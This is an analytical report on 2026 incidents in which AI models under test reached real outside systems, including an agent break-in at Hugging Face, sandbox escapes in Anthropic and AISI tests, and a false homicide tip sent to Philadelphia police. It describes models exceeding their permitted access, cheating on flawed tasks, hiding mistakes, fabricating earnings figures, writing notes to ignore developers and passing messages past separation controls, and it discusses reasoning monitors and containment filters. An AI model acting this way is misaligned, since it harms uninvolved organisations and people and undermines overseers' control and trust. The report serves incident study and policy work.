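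The monitor's descriptions need checking too, because an AI system writes them. The summary of the Grok case mentions "mandated corrective actions", but the commissioner had only made recommendations, and the companies had rejected the most important one.

Case reports are most likely to miss private harms. Anyone can see a sexualized image on X, but a chatbot can reinforce someone's delusion for months without anyone else knowing. Official complaints also miss cases. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count such images in its separate app. If only 1% of the estimated 3 million images were connected to Canada, there would have been 30,000.

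Such a database can still show that a harm is possible. Anyone planning an image editor in 2025 could have found many earlier cases of people using AI to make fake nude images of women and classmates, and those cases should have been enough to rule out a "low" rating.

Estimating a rate requires sampling all use and counting the problems in the sample. OpenAI did something like this in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, compared with a few hundred recorded incidents of every kind in the year. The estimate measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms, and a good answer may have kept some of them alive. Measuring the harm would require a long-term comparison with similar people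 who don't use ChatGPT.

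## Case reports of test runs that harmed outside parties

A model can also harm outsiders during a test, whether before or after its release. Safety testers often remove some of a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which is reasonable as long as the model can't affect anything outside the test. But in 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI were testing acted on real systems belonging to people uninvolved in the tests.

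### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Willison, the company didn't yet know which language model was behind the attack. Its security staff had detected and stopped the intrusion.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on July 21 the company said publicly that its models were responsible. OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts by July 10 and ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI therefore took about nine days to notice the activity, which Hugging Face had already detected.

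The models were taking a very hard test of hacking ability and got into outside systems to look for the answers. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also got into four accounts on other services.

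In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention any earlier warnings, but the August account does. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests, but the leaders in charge didn't know the significance of what the first team had seen. By July 8, the agents were online again. Before the Challenger disaster, knowledge of the danger similarly stayed within separate groups at NASA.

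OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because its researchers had improved the monitor using what they learned from this incident. Even an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The test probably contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI now trains models to stop, or to report the problem, when a task is impossible.

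It also locked away the research model, reported the software flaws to the vendor, notified the owners of other affected services and isolated its test environments more strictly. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. It gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defense.

### Two pauses and six more incidents

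On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment while it strengthened its research systems. By August 26, some of the work was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the cost and the delay to its research were significant.

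On September 16, it disclosed six more incidents. In three of them, as Fried and Sabin describe them, models used outside services in ways nobody had approved:

- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, in October 2025 and again in January, without asking the user.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.
- A model looked for other people's leaked credentials online. When it couldn't get the information it needed, it made up earnings figures.

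The other three disclosures mainly concerned OpenAI's own systems. Models hid mistakes during training, wrote instructions to themselves to ignore their developers, and passed messages between training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The message-passing closely resembles the events that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, so the six disclosures may not be six unrelated problems.

Four days later, on September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

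The August repairs hadn't fully solved the problem, but OpenAI had become much better at noticing it. Its monitoring detected the September model's behavior within minutes, although stopping the job took much longer.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. In the worst incident, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

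Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognized that its target was real and continued, the second considered the possibility but dismissed it, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

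The company notified the organizations on July 27 and published its report three days later, while it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

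AISI reported another incident on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers intended and affected real people and organizations in 9 of its 43 runs of one test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, a standard practice it has since ended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet.

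Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to seal off their tests, state clearly what is off limits and check that each task can be solved.

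The same document reports that by spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A flawed task can reward a model for cheating. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause this behavior, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of them.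 It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's hurry came from competition.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and ran commands on a server it should have left alone. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request.

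On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page didn't contain one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general.

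Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, as reported in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by these dates the delay was longer, at 81 days. They said in a statement, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must prevent their systems from giving the police false information.

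Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in all the cases in its October report. This seems right for the tip, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. But it was a near miss, because Anthropic's own precautions hadn't stopped the tip. If an investigator had read it, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

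Dillon and Tinsley found that people often treat a near miss as a success. Anthropic responded more cautiously, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models.

### Speed, completeness and notice

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
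|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

OpenAI was faster at every stage, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. The break-in at Hugging Face was large and easy to notice, and Hugging Face had already announced it, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping quiet for long. Its own six incidents took much longer to become public, up to 11 months for the earliest.

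Both companies publicly disclosed the cases with known dates within about two weeks of finding them. Most of the delay came before anyone had looked for them. This delay hurt the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered. In the database case, the models also obtained credentials, and the owner couldn't know to change them.

OpenAI's disclosures were poor at first but became more complete. Fortune (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack with the seven bullet points that OpenAI published alongside it. OpenAI published its much more revealing full report 36 days after admitting responsibility. That report included excerpts from the agents' reasoning and an admission that the company should have responded sooner. Outside reviewers also examined the case.

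Anthropic's first report was detailed but fairly favorable to the company. On July 30 Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later it described them as a security failure and also two alignment problems, saying the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI's first statement had also left out the missed warnings. Both companies' first accounts were more flattering than later ones, so outsiders should treat a company's first report of an incident as provisional.

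### More incidents or better detection

Between July and October, the public learned of more than a dozen cases in which models exceeded their limits. Either models were misbehaving more often, or companies had become better at finding such cases and more willing to admit them.

The dates suggest that better detection explains the sudden cluster of disclosures. The incidents were spread over almost a year, from October 2025 to September 2026, but nearly all the disclosures came between July and October 2026. Anthropic found its January and April cases only because OpenAI's admission prompted a review. Without that review, the record would understate how many incidents happened that spring.

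The companies' candor is harder to judge. Hugging Face and AISI published their own accounts, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have kept those incidents secret. Anthropic's first three cases are better evidence of candor, since the two organizations it reached hadn't noticed and might never have. Competition may have encouraged this openness, because a rival had just admitted to something worse, which made disclosure less damaging. Anthropic's report even lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

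Evidence also suggests that the behavior itself was becoming more common. OpenAI's researchers reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that cheating and unauthorized communication both increased during the run. Because they did this review in retrospect, a gradual improvement in monitoring can't explain the rise. But they chose that run because it had led to a disaster, and other runs may look different. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak internal controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models' abilities had both contributed.

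Raw counts don't show how careful each organization was, because so much depends on the test. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review led to its first three incidents, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's test the share was 9 in 43, or 21%. AISI deliberately gave a very capable model internet access, whereas Anthropic's figure covers many different tests and models.

The evidence fits both explanations. Better detection accounts for most of the timing, but the models were probably also causing more trouble. A company could measure the second effect by running today's monitor over the same number of comparable tests from each month and publishing the results by when each event happened rather than when it was discovered.

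### Rules that begin only at release

A rule that applied only from release would have missed most of these cases. It would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, which was never going to be released. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the false tip, so it would have passed a release check long before. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported in July. The incidents support his claim, though his organization would get more work if testing started earlier.

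OpenAI's own rules require safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. The research model that broke into Hugging Face was apparently below that threshold, so the rules did not require safeguards while it was being developed.

A model may be more dangerous to outsiders during testing than after its release. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same hacking test. Hugging Face didn't have the protections that customers would have had.

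Stricter testing before release could itself harm more outside parties. The agents behind the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards, very hard tasks and an unusually large amount of reasoning, all of which thorough testing calls for. If 1 run in 23,500 harms someone, requiring a million test runs instead of 100,000 would raise the expected number of harmful runs from about 4 to 43, unless the tests were also made safer.

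The rules would therefore have to apply from when a model first gets tools that could affect the outside world, and continue to cover experiments after release. They would also have to bind outside testers, since Anthropic's first four incidents happened in a partner's test environments and the next happened in a government institute's. Most of the measures Anthropic now asks its partners to take could be made legal requirements. These requirements would slow every developer's research, but applying them to all developers would at least keep the careful ones from falling behind.

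Such rules would reduce the risk, but some tests will still go wrong. Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to make a secure box for something much smarter than its makers. The people affected by these failures need prompt notice. The AI laws in California, New York and the EU set deadlines for telling governments. A deadline for telling victims could be much shorter, because a company can warn them to change their passwords before it knows why its model broke into their systems.
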